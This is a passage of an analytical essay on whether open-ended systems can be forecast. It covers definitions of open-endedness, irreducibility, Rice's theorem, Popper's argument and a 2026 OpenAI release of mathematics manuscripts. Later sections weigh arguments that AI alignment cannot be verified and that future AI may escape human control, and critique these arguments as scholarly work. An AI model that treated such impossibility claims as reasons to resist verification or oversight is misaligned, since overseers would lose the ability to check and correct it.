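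A comparison that Hughes and colleagues draw with economics suggests another defence. They liken novelty to George Shackle's concept of *potential surprise*, which is how much an outcome would surprise people if it occurred while they still saw the world as they do now. The observer who stops learning at time *t* is in this position. Hughes and colleagues add, in what they call "somewhat imprecisely" stated terms, that an open-ended system induces *Knightian uncertainty*, which is ignorance that nobody can express as a probability. Risk managers who cannot put a probability on harm cannot calculate an expected harm. Sheth and colleagues define safety as the ability to identify, assess and mitigate risks even when the artifacts are novel, so on their definition an unmeasurable risk is a failure of safety even if no harm follows.

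But the formulas do not imply Knightian uncertainty. The observer of the random walk knows the probability of every position at every time. Novelty requires predictions to get worse, but an observer can know exactly how much worse they will get. Whether Knightian uncertainty arises in a real system depends on what its observers know about its rules, and the definition does not specify what they know.

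### A definition without prediction

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, offer a simpler definition. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any given time, it will later generate a token that the observer considers new. A *token* is an artifact, and it counts as new if the observer judges it different enough from all the earlier ones. They prove that such a process must generate infinitely many distinct tokens, because another new one always follows.

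Under this definition, predictable open-ended systems exist, and Sigaud and colleagues describe two. One process sets an agent the goal of counting to ever larger numbers, and the other asks a robot to travel at speeds ever closer to its maximum. Both are open-ended for an undemanding observer, who can predict every number exactly and knows that the robot's top speed limits every goal. Sigaud and colleagues consider these cases trivial and suggest excluding them by having observers require tokens to be "substantially new" or "interestingly new", or by requiring the process to generate new kinds of goals as well as new goals.

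This definition and the one from Hughes and colleagues each admit a system that the other excludes. Hughes and colleagues present theirs as compatible with this one but more precise, because they specify that "new" means unpredictable under the observer's current model. The comparison below uses the loss version and an observer who knows the system's rules and treats any difference between artifacts as new.

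| System | Open-ended for Hughes and colleagues? | Open-ended for Sigaud and colleagues? | What the observer can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 1, 2, 3… | No, the loss is always zero | Yes | Every artifact |
| Separate coin tosses | No, the loss never changes | No, two outputs | About half will be heads |
| The switch | Yes | No, two outputs | The next output, with 90% accuracy |
| The random walk | Yes | Yes | A range of positions for any horizon |
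| The record of all tosses so far | Yes | Yes | The length of every artifact and how it begins |

Sigaud and colleagues' definition is also very demanding because it requires a system to keep producing new tokens forever. A system that can only write programs of 100 instructions must eventually run out of new ones, though there are so many that no observer will ever see it run out. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that agents have finite lifespans, and that a process with finitely many goals might seem open-ended in practice. They also point out that confirming the property by observation would mean waiting forever. Observation cannot refute it either, because the next new token may always come later, so the question can only be settled by reasoning from the system's rules.

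### What unpredictability leaves out of creativity

Hughes and colleagues' definition doesn't reliably exclude systems that are continually "novel" but otherwise uninteresting, such as white noise on a television, although they say it can. Separate coin tosses fail the test, but a random walk, which is a running total of the same tosses, passes it, and few people would call adding up tosses creative.

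Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could keep producing novel and learnable policies without gaining any information that would help it perform better. The switch is an extreme case, since there is nothing for it to get better at. Their alternative definition applies to environments in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. For each level of reward, they calculate the least information about the environment that an agent would need to reach it. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep reaching levels that require more and more information, at a steady rate. This ties open-endedness to improvement, but it requires a reward, and a system such as POET has no overall reward.

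A defender of Hughes and colleagues could reply that the loss can measure improvement if the observer chooses it well. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) do something like this in *ROTATE*, where they train an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in cooking and foraging games. Their program repeatedly generates a new teammate with whom the agent does badly, then trains the agent with all the teammates generated so far. They treat the agent as the observer, the teammates as the artifacts and the agent's *regret* as the loss. Regret is the gap between the score a teammate would get with an ideal partner and the score it gets with the agent, so a lower loss means better cooperation.

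The evidence for learnability is that the agent's scores with teammates outside its training rise during training. Wang and colleagues argue that the novelty condition holds "by construction", because the program generates each teammate to maximise regret. But the program maximises the current agent's regret, while the novelty condition concerns an agent frozen at an earlier time and all the teammates that come later. In most of the games, the highest regret in each round fell as training went on. In the foraging game, where the maximum score is 0.5, these peaks were typically below 0.1. The decline is compatible with novelty, because the current agent was improving and a frozen one would not have been. To test the condition, researchers would have to keep an early copy of the agent and pair it with every later teammate.

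Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, identify a kind of creativity that neither improvement nor surprise captures. They distinguish between solving a problem within a given frame and changing the frame by inventing a new concept, such as number or entropy. They call a new concept *generative* for a family of tasks if it shortens the solutions by more than the length of its own description and makes some tasks solvable that were out of reach within the same search budget. Some programs already invent such concepts on a small scale. DreamCoder, for example, turns recurring fragments of its programs into reusable functions, although people supply its tasks and its way of checking answers.

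By this measure, a good new concept makes many things easier to describe, which is close to learnability and almost the reverse of novelty. The random walk becomes less predictable forever without producing any concept. A useful concept would be just as useful if an observer could predict it.

Cao and Yang also describe a *verifier gap*. The value of a new concept may show only in tasks that nobody can yet express, so no existing test can measure it. If the same is true of harm, an observer who wants to rule out a dangerous artifact may lack the terms to write the test. This would support Sheth and colleagues' conclusion better than the novelty condition does, because it depends on what an observer can describe, not on how improbable the artifact is. However, Cao and Yang make the point about value, and people can often describe a harm without understanding its cause. A doctor in 1850 could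 count smallpox deaths without the modern concept of a virus, though the doctor could not have used that count to predict which new disease would appear.

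## Computational irreducibility and undecidability as limits on forecasting

The observer of the random walk could predict a great deal because its rules were known and very simple. But the theory of computation describes deterministic systems that are hard to predict even when their rules are simple and fully known. A system is *computationally irreducible* if finding its state after *n* steps takes about as much work as running it for *n* steps. A yes-or-no question about a class of cases is *undecidable* if no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case. If open-ended systems are irreducible, or if questions about their future are undecidable, people may be unable to forecast them however well they understand the rules.

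### Rules with and without a formula

An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram, who studied them in the 1980s, numbered them from 0 to 255.

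Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rows begin 1, 101, 10001, 1010101, 100000001. This is Pascal's triangle with odd numbers shown as black cells, even numbers as white cells, and an extra white cell between each pair of neighbouring numbers. If the first row is row 0, the cell 2*j* places from the left end of row *n* is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of *j* has a 1 in the same position in *n*. Finding the colour of a cell in row one million therefore means comparing two numbers of at most 20 binary digits, whereas running the automaton that far takes about a trillion cell updates.

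Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour, or the opposite colour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. Starting from one black cell, the rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111, 110010001 and so on, and the pattern soon looks random. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, see no reasonable way to write down the *n*th row directly. For rule 90, they can write it down in time proportional to *n*, whereas producing all the rows up to it takes time proportional to *n*².

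Wolfram conjectured that most systems with complicated behaviour have no shortcut. Failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists, and even stating the conjecture precisely is difficult. For any particular row of a cellular automaton, the fastest program just prints the answer, so the definition has to concern a single program that computes row *n* for every *n*. Zwirn and Delahaye also reject the requirement that such a program pass through exactly the same rows as the automaton, because it could compute slightly altered rows and correct the last one. They require it to pass through approximations of the rows, from which another program can quickly recover the real ones. They prove that there is no faster way to compute a system that is irreducible in this sense than to simulate it. But *Explaining Emergence* (2023) says that a rigorous proof of irreducibility is still missing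 for rule 110, one of the main candidates.

A weaker result has been proved for rule 110, which Matthew Cook showed is *universal*, meaning it can run any program given a suitable starting state. Speeding up a universal machine on all its inputs would speed up every program it runs. This is impossible beyond a small factor, because some tasks can be done in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*² steps. So no method can speed up rule 110 beyond a certain limit on every starting row. The result doesn't rule out a smaller speed-up, because translating programs into rows of cells adds steps, or a large speed-up from one particular start, such as a single black cell.

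### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H could always answer this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program *p* and uses H to find out whether *p* stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H answers that *p* stops, and stops if H answers that *p* runs forever.

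When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H's answer is that D stops, and it stops if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists. Alan Turing published this result in 1936, and the proof holds no matter how fast or cleverly written H is.

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided some programs have the property and others don't. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. Suppose the property is "prints a recipe for a poison on some input", and *q* is a program that has it. Take any program M and input *w*, and build a new program that runs M on *w*, discards the result, and then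 behaves like *q*. The new program has the property if M stops on *w*, and prints nothing otherwise. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program has this property would therefore solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or running time. Anyone can check whether a program contains a network instruction by reading it, and whether it stops within a million steps on a given input by running it for that many steps.

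### A theorem about open-ended evolution

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) applies these ideas to open-endedness. It covers deterministic systems whose state at any time *t* can be computed from the initial state. Its definitions use *K*(*x*), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x*, and *K*(*x*|*y*), the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *y*.

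They call a system *adapted* to an environment E at some time if *K*(E | state) ≤ ε, meaning that a program of at most ε bits can compute a description of the environment from the system's state. For example, an organism might carry enough information for a short program to compute the location of its food. The environment may change, and a system *weakly converges* to it if the system is adapted at infinitely many times.

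A system shows *open-ended evolution*, for a chosen measure of complexity, if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues point out that this definition is too easy to satisfy, since a program that lists all strings in order qualifies when the measure is *K*. *Strong* open-ended evolution also requires that any drops in complexity stay small compared with the level already reached, so complexity eventually stays above any fixed level.

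They use three measures that are low for both very regular objects and random ones. *Sophistication* splits a near-shortest description of an object into a program that captures its structure and data that fill in the random details, and counts only the length of the program. *Coarse sophistication* does the same but adds a penalty for descriptions longer than necessary. *Busy beaver logical depth* reflects how long a short program takes to produce the object, on a scale set by the longest-running programs that eventually stop.

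By their theorem, if a weakly converging system's adapted states show strong open-ended evolution under these measures, no algorithm can compute the sequence of times at which the system is adapted. If one could, the thousandth adapted state could be described by that algorithm, the system's rules and the number 1,000, and only the number would change from one adapted state to the next. Infinitely many whole numbers are random, meaning that no program much shorter than the number itself can produce it. The adapted states at those positions would amount to a fixed program plus random data, so their complexity would stay low, growing at most like the logarithm of a logarithm. Complexity would therefore keep falling back, which strong open-ended evolution rules out. As a corollary, any algorithm can find only finitely many of the adaptation times.

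The theorem assumes that the system's future states are computable, so anyone with enough time can run the system to step one billion and look at its state. But when the system will be adapted is undecidable.

The definitions also make the result weaker than it sounds. An algorithm can compute the states and environments one after another and try every program of at most ε bits on each, running all the trials in parallel. It will eventually find every time at which the system is adapted, though not in order. But by the corollary, no algorithm can find infinitely many adaptation times. So if the adaptation times are all the times when the system is adapted, no computable system in a computable environment can meet the theorem's conditions. If they are a selected subset, examples may exist, but the undecidability may come from the selection. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give one example,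 a version of Gregory Chaitin's model of evolution in which programs evolve to name ever larger numbers. Running it would require solving the halting problem, so it isn't computable and lies outside the class of systems that the theorem covers.

The theorem makes two other assumptions that matter for AI. The system must have infinitely many states and run forever, because a program can print any finite list of adaptation times. The complexity measures must also rate random objects as simple. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for every adequate measure of this kind, but they had not extended it to Charles Bennett's original version of logical depth, and they mention an algorithm of Bennett's that seems to contradict their conjecture. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness does not refer to complexity or adaptation, so a system can satisfy it without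 meeting the theorem's conditions.

### From all programs to one system

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues use Rice's theorem to argue that no single method can decide whether any given AI model satisfies a non-trivial test of alignment. The theorem does not show that any particular program is hard to assess. For example, AlphaZero's network performs a fixed number of operations for each position, so it always stops. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build guaranteed properties, including a guarantee that the system stops, into its architecture instead of trying to verify them afterwards.

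In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues, against an earlier paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether it is possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral. The theorem applies to properties of input-output behaviour, and these traits need not be such properties.

I think the best argument for applying Rice's theorem to open-ended systems is that the designer has to approve in advance the whole class of programs that the system might write. In a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, those programs can be almost anything, which rules out a perfect automatic test of their behaviour. But the designer can restrict what the system is able to produce, as with the interpreter that had no network instructions. If the programming language allows only loops whose number of repetitions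 is fixed before they start, every program stops. Some questions are still undecidable in that language, such as whether a program outputs zero on all of infinitely many inputs. The system can also discard any program that lacks a proof of safety, because checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is not.

Questions about what a program does within a time limit are decidable, but answering them can take an infeasible amount of computation. Running a program for a million steps on a given input shows whether it prints a forbidden word in that time. Doing this for every possible input may be hopeless. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs of 100 bits, and testing a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years. A proof can sometimes cover all of them at once, but no method always works much faster than running the program. Suppose H could always tell, in only a thousand steps, whether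 a program stops within a million steps. A program that used H on itself and then did the opposite of what H predicted would again make H wrong.

Real computers also have finite memory, so a deterministic program that runs long enough without stopping must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. This makes halting decidable in principle, but it helps very little in practice because a memory of 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

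### Simple laws in complicated systems

Even when the fine detail has no shortcut, some coarser description may have one. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on all 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. Their method, *coarse-graining*, groups the cells into blocks of *N*, replaces each block with a single symbol, and looks for a simpler automaton that predicts the symbols exactly. For every possible starting row, running the original for *N* steps and then replacing the blocks had to give the same result as replacing the blocks first and running the new automaton for one step.

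One success was rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns. Under this rule a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with one black cell if all three were black, and with one white cell otherwise. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. This gives a formula for the blocks, in which a block will be all black after 30 steps only if the 63 cells centred on it were all black at the start. The chance of that is about one in 10¹⁹ if the starting row is random. An observer who can't predict the pattern can still be nearly certain that a given block will not be all black.

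Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. That number overstates how much they could predict, because some of the coarse-grainings are trivial. For example, rule 110 coarse-grains to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step. They replaced each block of five cells with a black cell if the block was 01010 and a white cell otherwise. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. This fact is of little interest to most people, but it is an invariant of a universal system, about which other questions are undecidable. Anyone can verify it by checking that none of the 128 possible rows of seven cells produces 01010.

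The 16 failures include rule 30. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, wrote a faster search that handled blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 failures. They leave open whether these rules can be coarse-grained at all. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that the chance of finding a coarse-graining approaches certainty as the blocks get larger. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) remarks that rule 30 seems impossible to coarse-grain.

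Rule 30 has a simple law for averages. Suppose a fair coin toss decides the colour of each cell in the starting row. Each new colour is the left neighbour's colour, possibly switched, and switching a fair coin toss leaves it fair. The new colours are also independent of each other, so the same argument applies at every step. After any number of steps, each cell is black with probability exactly 1/2, and a stretch of 10,000 cells has about a 95% chance of containing between 4,900 and 5,100 black ones. This forecast never gets worse, even if nobody can compute an individual cell without running the automaton. It does not apply to the pattern that grows from a single black cell, because that start isn't random.

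Israeli and Goldenfeld show that irreducible detail does not rule out useful forecasts, but someone still has to find a law for the quantity that matters. Nobody can choose which coarse descriptions of an AI system will have simple laws. The total computing power the system uses may follow a simple law even if the number of dangerous artifacts it produces does not.

### Recent arguments from undecidability

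*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) looks experimentally for a link between undecidability and open-endedness. A *random Boolean network* is a set of on-off switches, each of which updates according to the states of a few others. Biologists use these networks as simple models of interacting genes. The researchers generated 1,000 networks of 100 switches at each of 18 levels of connectivity and ran them for a million steps. Their score, Ω, is higher for networks that settle into one repeating cycle after another and stay in each for a while. They compared ordinary networks with versions that switched at random between sets of rules, contained contradictory rules, or made rules depend on context.

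Most of the altered networks scored higher in at least some conditions. When all switches updated together, random switching between rule sets did best at low connectivity, and context-dependent rules at high connectivity. When the researchers varied the wiring and made the order of updates random, the advantage of switching between rule sets almost disappeared.

López-Díaz and colleagues call these mechanisms "undecidability-adjacent" and conclude that they enable sustained novelty. The evidence that undecidability plays a role is weak. A network of 100 switches has a finite number of states, 2¹⁰⁰, so whether it reaches a given state is decidable. The baseline was bound to do badly, because an ordinary deterministic network eventually settles into a single cycle, which drives its Ω towards zero in a long enough run. The researchers also plotted each mechanism at the settings that gave it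 the best overall score. The experiment shows that some kinds of disturbance keep a network moving between cycles, while others, such as random changes to individual rules, destroy the cycles. López-Díaz and colleagues describe Ω as a measure of one aspect of open-endedness over a limited period, not a test of open-ended evolution in general.

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the much stronger claim that any truly autonomous system must be unpredictable from outside. He defines an autonomous agent as one that has internal states, generates actions from them, and can both read and change its environment. He argues that an autonomous agent able to pursue arbitrary goals must be universal, so questions about its future are undecidable. His proof builds a universal machine that fits the definition, which shows that an autonomous agent *can* be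 universal, not that it must be. A heating controller with a timer also fits the definition, since it has internal states, acts on them and changes the temperature it measures, but it has only a few states and is easy to predict. Azadi's conclusion depends mostly on the requirement to pursue arbitrary goals, and no real machine with finite memory is universal in the strict sense.

Azadi then argues that undecidability implies irreducibility. His reasoning is that if a shortcut existed, one could use it to check future states one by one until the property appeared. But ordinary simulation already allows this. Both methods would confirm the property if it ever appeared, but neither could confirm that it never will, so the existence of a shortcut would not contradict undecidability. Azadi acknowledges that his framework often assumes unlimited resources and is hard to test on physical systems.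 He also denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, so even if his theorems held, he would not apply their conclusion about autonomy to AI.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines undecidability with chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present state grow exponentially, at a rate λ. If the initial error is ε and the largest acceptable error is δ, predictions fail after about

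T = (1/λ) log (δ/*C*ε)

steps, where *C* is a constant. Suppose that errors double at every step and *C* is 1. An initial error of one millionth then reaches one tenth after about 17 steps, and measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 more. This is a serious limit on forecasting the weather or a robot's surroundings. It is less serious for a program on a digital computer, since someone with an exact copy of its state has no measurement error, though the program's inputs from the outside world would still be uncertain.

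Ganguly's new proposition is that an agent cannot compute, for arbitrary environments, how far ahead it can predict accurately. He claims no new result about chaos or undecidability on their own. He only sketches a proof, asserting that the question relates to the halting problem without showing how to reduce one to the other. The proposition is plausible for all environments taken together, but it doesn't rule out finding the prediction horizon in particular cases. Someone who knows λ, *C* and the measurement error for one system can estimate its horizon from Ganguly's formula.

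### The impossibility that remains

Rice's theorem still rules out a perfect safety checker, one that can take any program as input, always gives an answer and is never wrong. More computing power, better data or greater intelligence will not change this, because the proof requires only that the checker follow an algorithm. Developers can build a checker with any two of these three properties if they restrict the programs, allow it to answer "don't know", or accept some mistakes.

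A checker that never approves an unsafe program must also reject infinitely many safe ones. If it wrongly rejected only finitely many, adding a list of those programs would make it a perfect checker, which Rice's theorem rules out. An open-ended system that keeps only approved programs could therefore lose harmless discoveries. The theorem does not determine whether the lost programs would be valuable, or whether the system could have found an equivalent program that the checker approves.

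## The argument that the future growth of knowledge cannot be predicted

The limits in the theory of computation apply to programs that forecast or check other programs. The philosopher Karl Popper made a broader argument, about anyone or anything that acquires knowledge. He presented it in 1957 in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against historicism, his name for the view that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. He said that his argument held for calculating machines as well as for human scientists, and some writers on AI safety have since taken it up.

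### Popper's argument

Popper claimed to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons". The main steps are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.

An essay in Mises Wire calls the second premise, that the future growth of knowledge cannot be predicted, the key step in the argument, and Popper thought so too. He found it convincing in itself, because nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation set in the Stone Age. Someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the first speaker describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. By describing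 the wheel, the speaker has already invented it, so nobody can invent it in the next ten years.

Popper also claimed to have a proof that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results. Suppose a computer tries to work out today everything that it will have calculated by tomorrow. Its forecast must cover all the work it does in the meantime, including the forecasting itself. The computer would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on, and it could not finish before tomorrow. Popper argued that scientists who exchange results make up one large predictor, so a society cannot predict its own future knowledge either.

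The proof shows only that a predictor can't predict all of its own results before it produces them. A computer can still predict some of its results. For example, a program that prints 7 at noon every day can correctly announce at nine in the morning that it will print 7.

David Deutsch, a physicist who follows Popper, gives his own version of the argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes *prediction*, which follows from a good explanation, from *prophecy*, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Astronomers predict eclipses, but Thomas Malthus was prophesying in 1798 when he argued that population would outgrow the food supply, because the outcome depended on farming methods that nobody had invented. Deutsch thinks this differs from ordinary uncertainty. People in 1900 couldn't have given nuclear power or the internet a probability, because they had no idea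 of either.

### How far the premises reach

Knowledge influences history, as few people would deny, but it is not the only influence. The number of 40-year-olds in 2050 depends mostly on how many babies were born in 2010, whatever anyone discovers in between. Popper accepted this, writing that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects them, and that economists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. The first premise is also a generalisation about what drives history, so Popper's argument relies on at least one modest claim of the kind he distrusted. The Mises Wire essay mentions another objection, that Marx described tendencies and not inevitable stages. If so, Popper was wrong about Marx but could still be right about historicism.

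The second premise is strongest when the forecast has to contain the discovery itself, because anyone who can write out next year's proof already has it. But people can often state a result long before they can prove it. Mathematicians knew what Fermat's Last Theorem said for about 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and they could have forecast a proof without knowing how it would work.

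People can even put limits on what they themselves will come to believe. A consistent forecaster's probability for a hypothesis today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. If it were lower, they would already have a reason to raise it. So someone who gives a hypothesis a 30% chance today should put the chance of later becoming at least 95% sure of it at no more than 0.30/0.95, or about 32%. This works only for hypotheses the forecaster can already state, so it does not answer Deutsch's point about the internet.

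Popper's proof covers only a predictor's own future results, so it doesn't rule out prediction by an outsider. As with the soup of self-copying programs, an outsider with the code and the seed could run a copy ahead of the system, but the outsider would then have made the discovery first. If the outsider tells the system, the two become one of Popper's interacting groups, and the system may go on to do something different. A dangerous discovery would also be dangerous in the copy, so running a copy doesn't remove the risk.

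Popper thought that knowledge grows as species do, by blind variation followed by selection. *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (Aliman, Elands et al., 2020) cites research in cognitive science against this view. A person working on a problem has a rough idea of what a solution would look like, and this narrows the ideas that come to mind. Biological evolution has no goal that guides variation in this way. To the extent that a goal guides a person's search, an observer who knows the goal can roughly predict what kind of discoveries the person will make, even without being able to name them.

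### The 722 manuscripts

A release by the AI company OpenAI is a good test of these distinctions. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. The results came from an evaluation that gave the model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results followed one fixed procedure, which used on average as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

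Nobody without access to the model could have written out the proofs on 5 October. Even specialists can be surprised by a result close to their own work. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach that the AI used, told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock". But the problem was in its simplest terms a yes-or-no question, as Smithsonian Magazine explains, so anyone could have listed both answers in advance and given each a probability.

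An outsider could also have forecast that the October release would be large. OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August. In September it said that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI said this had taken less than a month of training. The October release was easy to forecast because OpenAI already had the results when it made the September claim. Extrapolating from these numbers is much harder, because OpenAI chose which results to announce each time.

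OpenAI could have made a better forecast while the evaluation was still running. If it had picked 400 of the 4,000 problems at random, and 37 of them had led to publishable results, a standard calculation would have given a 95% range of about 260 to 480 for the whole set, without anyone knowing any of the remaining proofs. These numbers are invented, but the method needs only a fixed list of problems and a consistent rule for what counts as a result. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such a list, a curated set of open problems that serves as a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics.

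Nobody outside OpenAI has such a list for the October release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the manuscripts are the results the company judged significant enough to publish, so 372 out of about 4,000 is not a success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model came up with some of the questions, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the topics would have been harder to forecast, because some of the questions would have been new as well as the results.

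A forecast about a stated milestone can also turn out wrong. In 2025, prediction markets gave an AI less than a 20% chance of winning a gold medal that year at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In July, OpenAI reported that a model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* notes that the markets used slightly stricter criteria. This one result is weak evidence about how well calibrated the markets were, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. It does show that people can make such forecasts despite Popper's argument.

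### How many of the results are right

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. These numbers are a minimum, since mathematicians have not yet checked most of the collection. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. That is a statistical forecast, made without knowing which manuscripts are wrong.

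Infobae reported in late November 2026 that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean allows a guarantee about discoveries that nobody has made yet. If OpenAI had published only results that Lean accepted, it could have promised beforehand that every formal statement in the collection followed from Lean's axioms, assuming that the checker itself was sound. But it also published results without Lean versions, so more than half of the main results still depended on people reading the proofs.

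The guarantee would also cover only the formal statement. Techno-Science points out that a Lean proof does not establish that a result is new or important. The proof may also differ from the one in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

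### Limits that new knowledge can break

Popper's argument against forecasting history is compatible with knowing that some things will never happen. In the same book he argues that every law of nature can be stated as a claim that something cannot happen, such as "You can't carry water in a sieve", and he thought that social science could find laws of this kind too.

New knowledge can remove a limit that exists only because of present ignorance. Deutsch holds that anything the laws of physics allow can be achieved by someone with the right knowledge. On this view, if nobody can open a lock, the reason may be only that nobody has worked out how. A limit on what a system that makes discoveries can do is reliable only if it rests on something discoveries can't change, such as a theorem or a law of physics.

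OpenAI's mathematics may provide an example. Computer scientists had long assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a particular problem. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had disproved the hypothesis. If the disproof holds, anyone who used the hypothesis to bound what future algorithms could do relied on a false limit. Discoveries can also make limits firmer. The 6 October release included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had used to derive many conditional limits for algorithms. Mathematicians had confirmed neither result when these reports appeared.

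### Self-prediction and AI safety

An essay by Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum on the Effective Altruism Forum uses a similar idea, without citing Popper or Deutsch, to argue that highly intelligent AI may be impossible to make provably safe. They assume that no intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons to find out what it will decide. They think that any method for determining with certainty whether such a system will behave safely must be simpler than the system, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could run any method simpler than itself. The system could then use the method to find out what it was going to decide before deliberating. This contradicts the assumption, so they conclude that no such method exists.

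They concede that they have no proof of the starting assumption and rely on its being intuitively plausible. They accept that an outside observer with enough information might predict a decision, though only with more computation than the decision takes. They also accept that people routinely predict their own decisions with high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner, so the argument doesn't apply to probabilistic forecasts of safety. They reply that the stakes are too high to accept a probability without a provable margin of error, and that nobody has a reliable way to get such a margin for systems like these.

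They also appeal to the *good regulator theorem*, a result about control systems by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. They take it to mean that a controller must have the same structure as whatever it controls, so a program that kept an advanced AI safe would be about as complex and as dangerous as the AI. The theorem shows only that the simplest optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, and it may respond to many states identically. A speed limiter can control a lorry's top speed without containing a model of the driver.

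The argument's main weakness is that a system may be certain of some property of its decision even when it can't predict the decision itself. A chess program that has not yet chosen a move can be certain that its dark-squared bishop will not end up on a light square. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore applies to guarantees about what a system will choose when it is able to choose something harmful. It doesn't apply to guarantees that come from removing the harmful options, although removing them is hard for a system that acts in the outside world.

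Aliman and colleagues quote Popper's claim about societies to argue that nobody can say which field of research will produce what they call *Type II* AI, hypothetical systems that can ask themselves what they could have done differently and why. The behaviour of these systems would depend on knowledge they had not yet created, so Aliman and colleagues expect that people could not control them the way they control present-day AI. They recommend methods that correct errors, such as response teams, alongside preventive measures, and oppose research bans. They take the same approach to human misuse of ordinary AI, since nobody can predict what creative attackers will think of.

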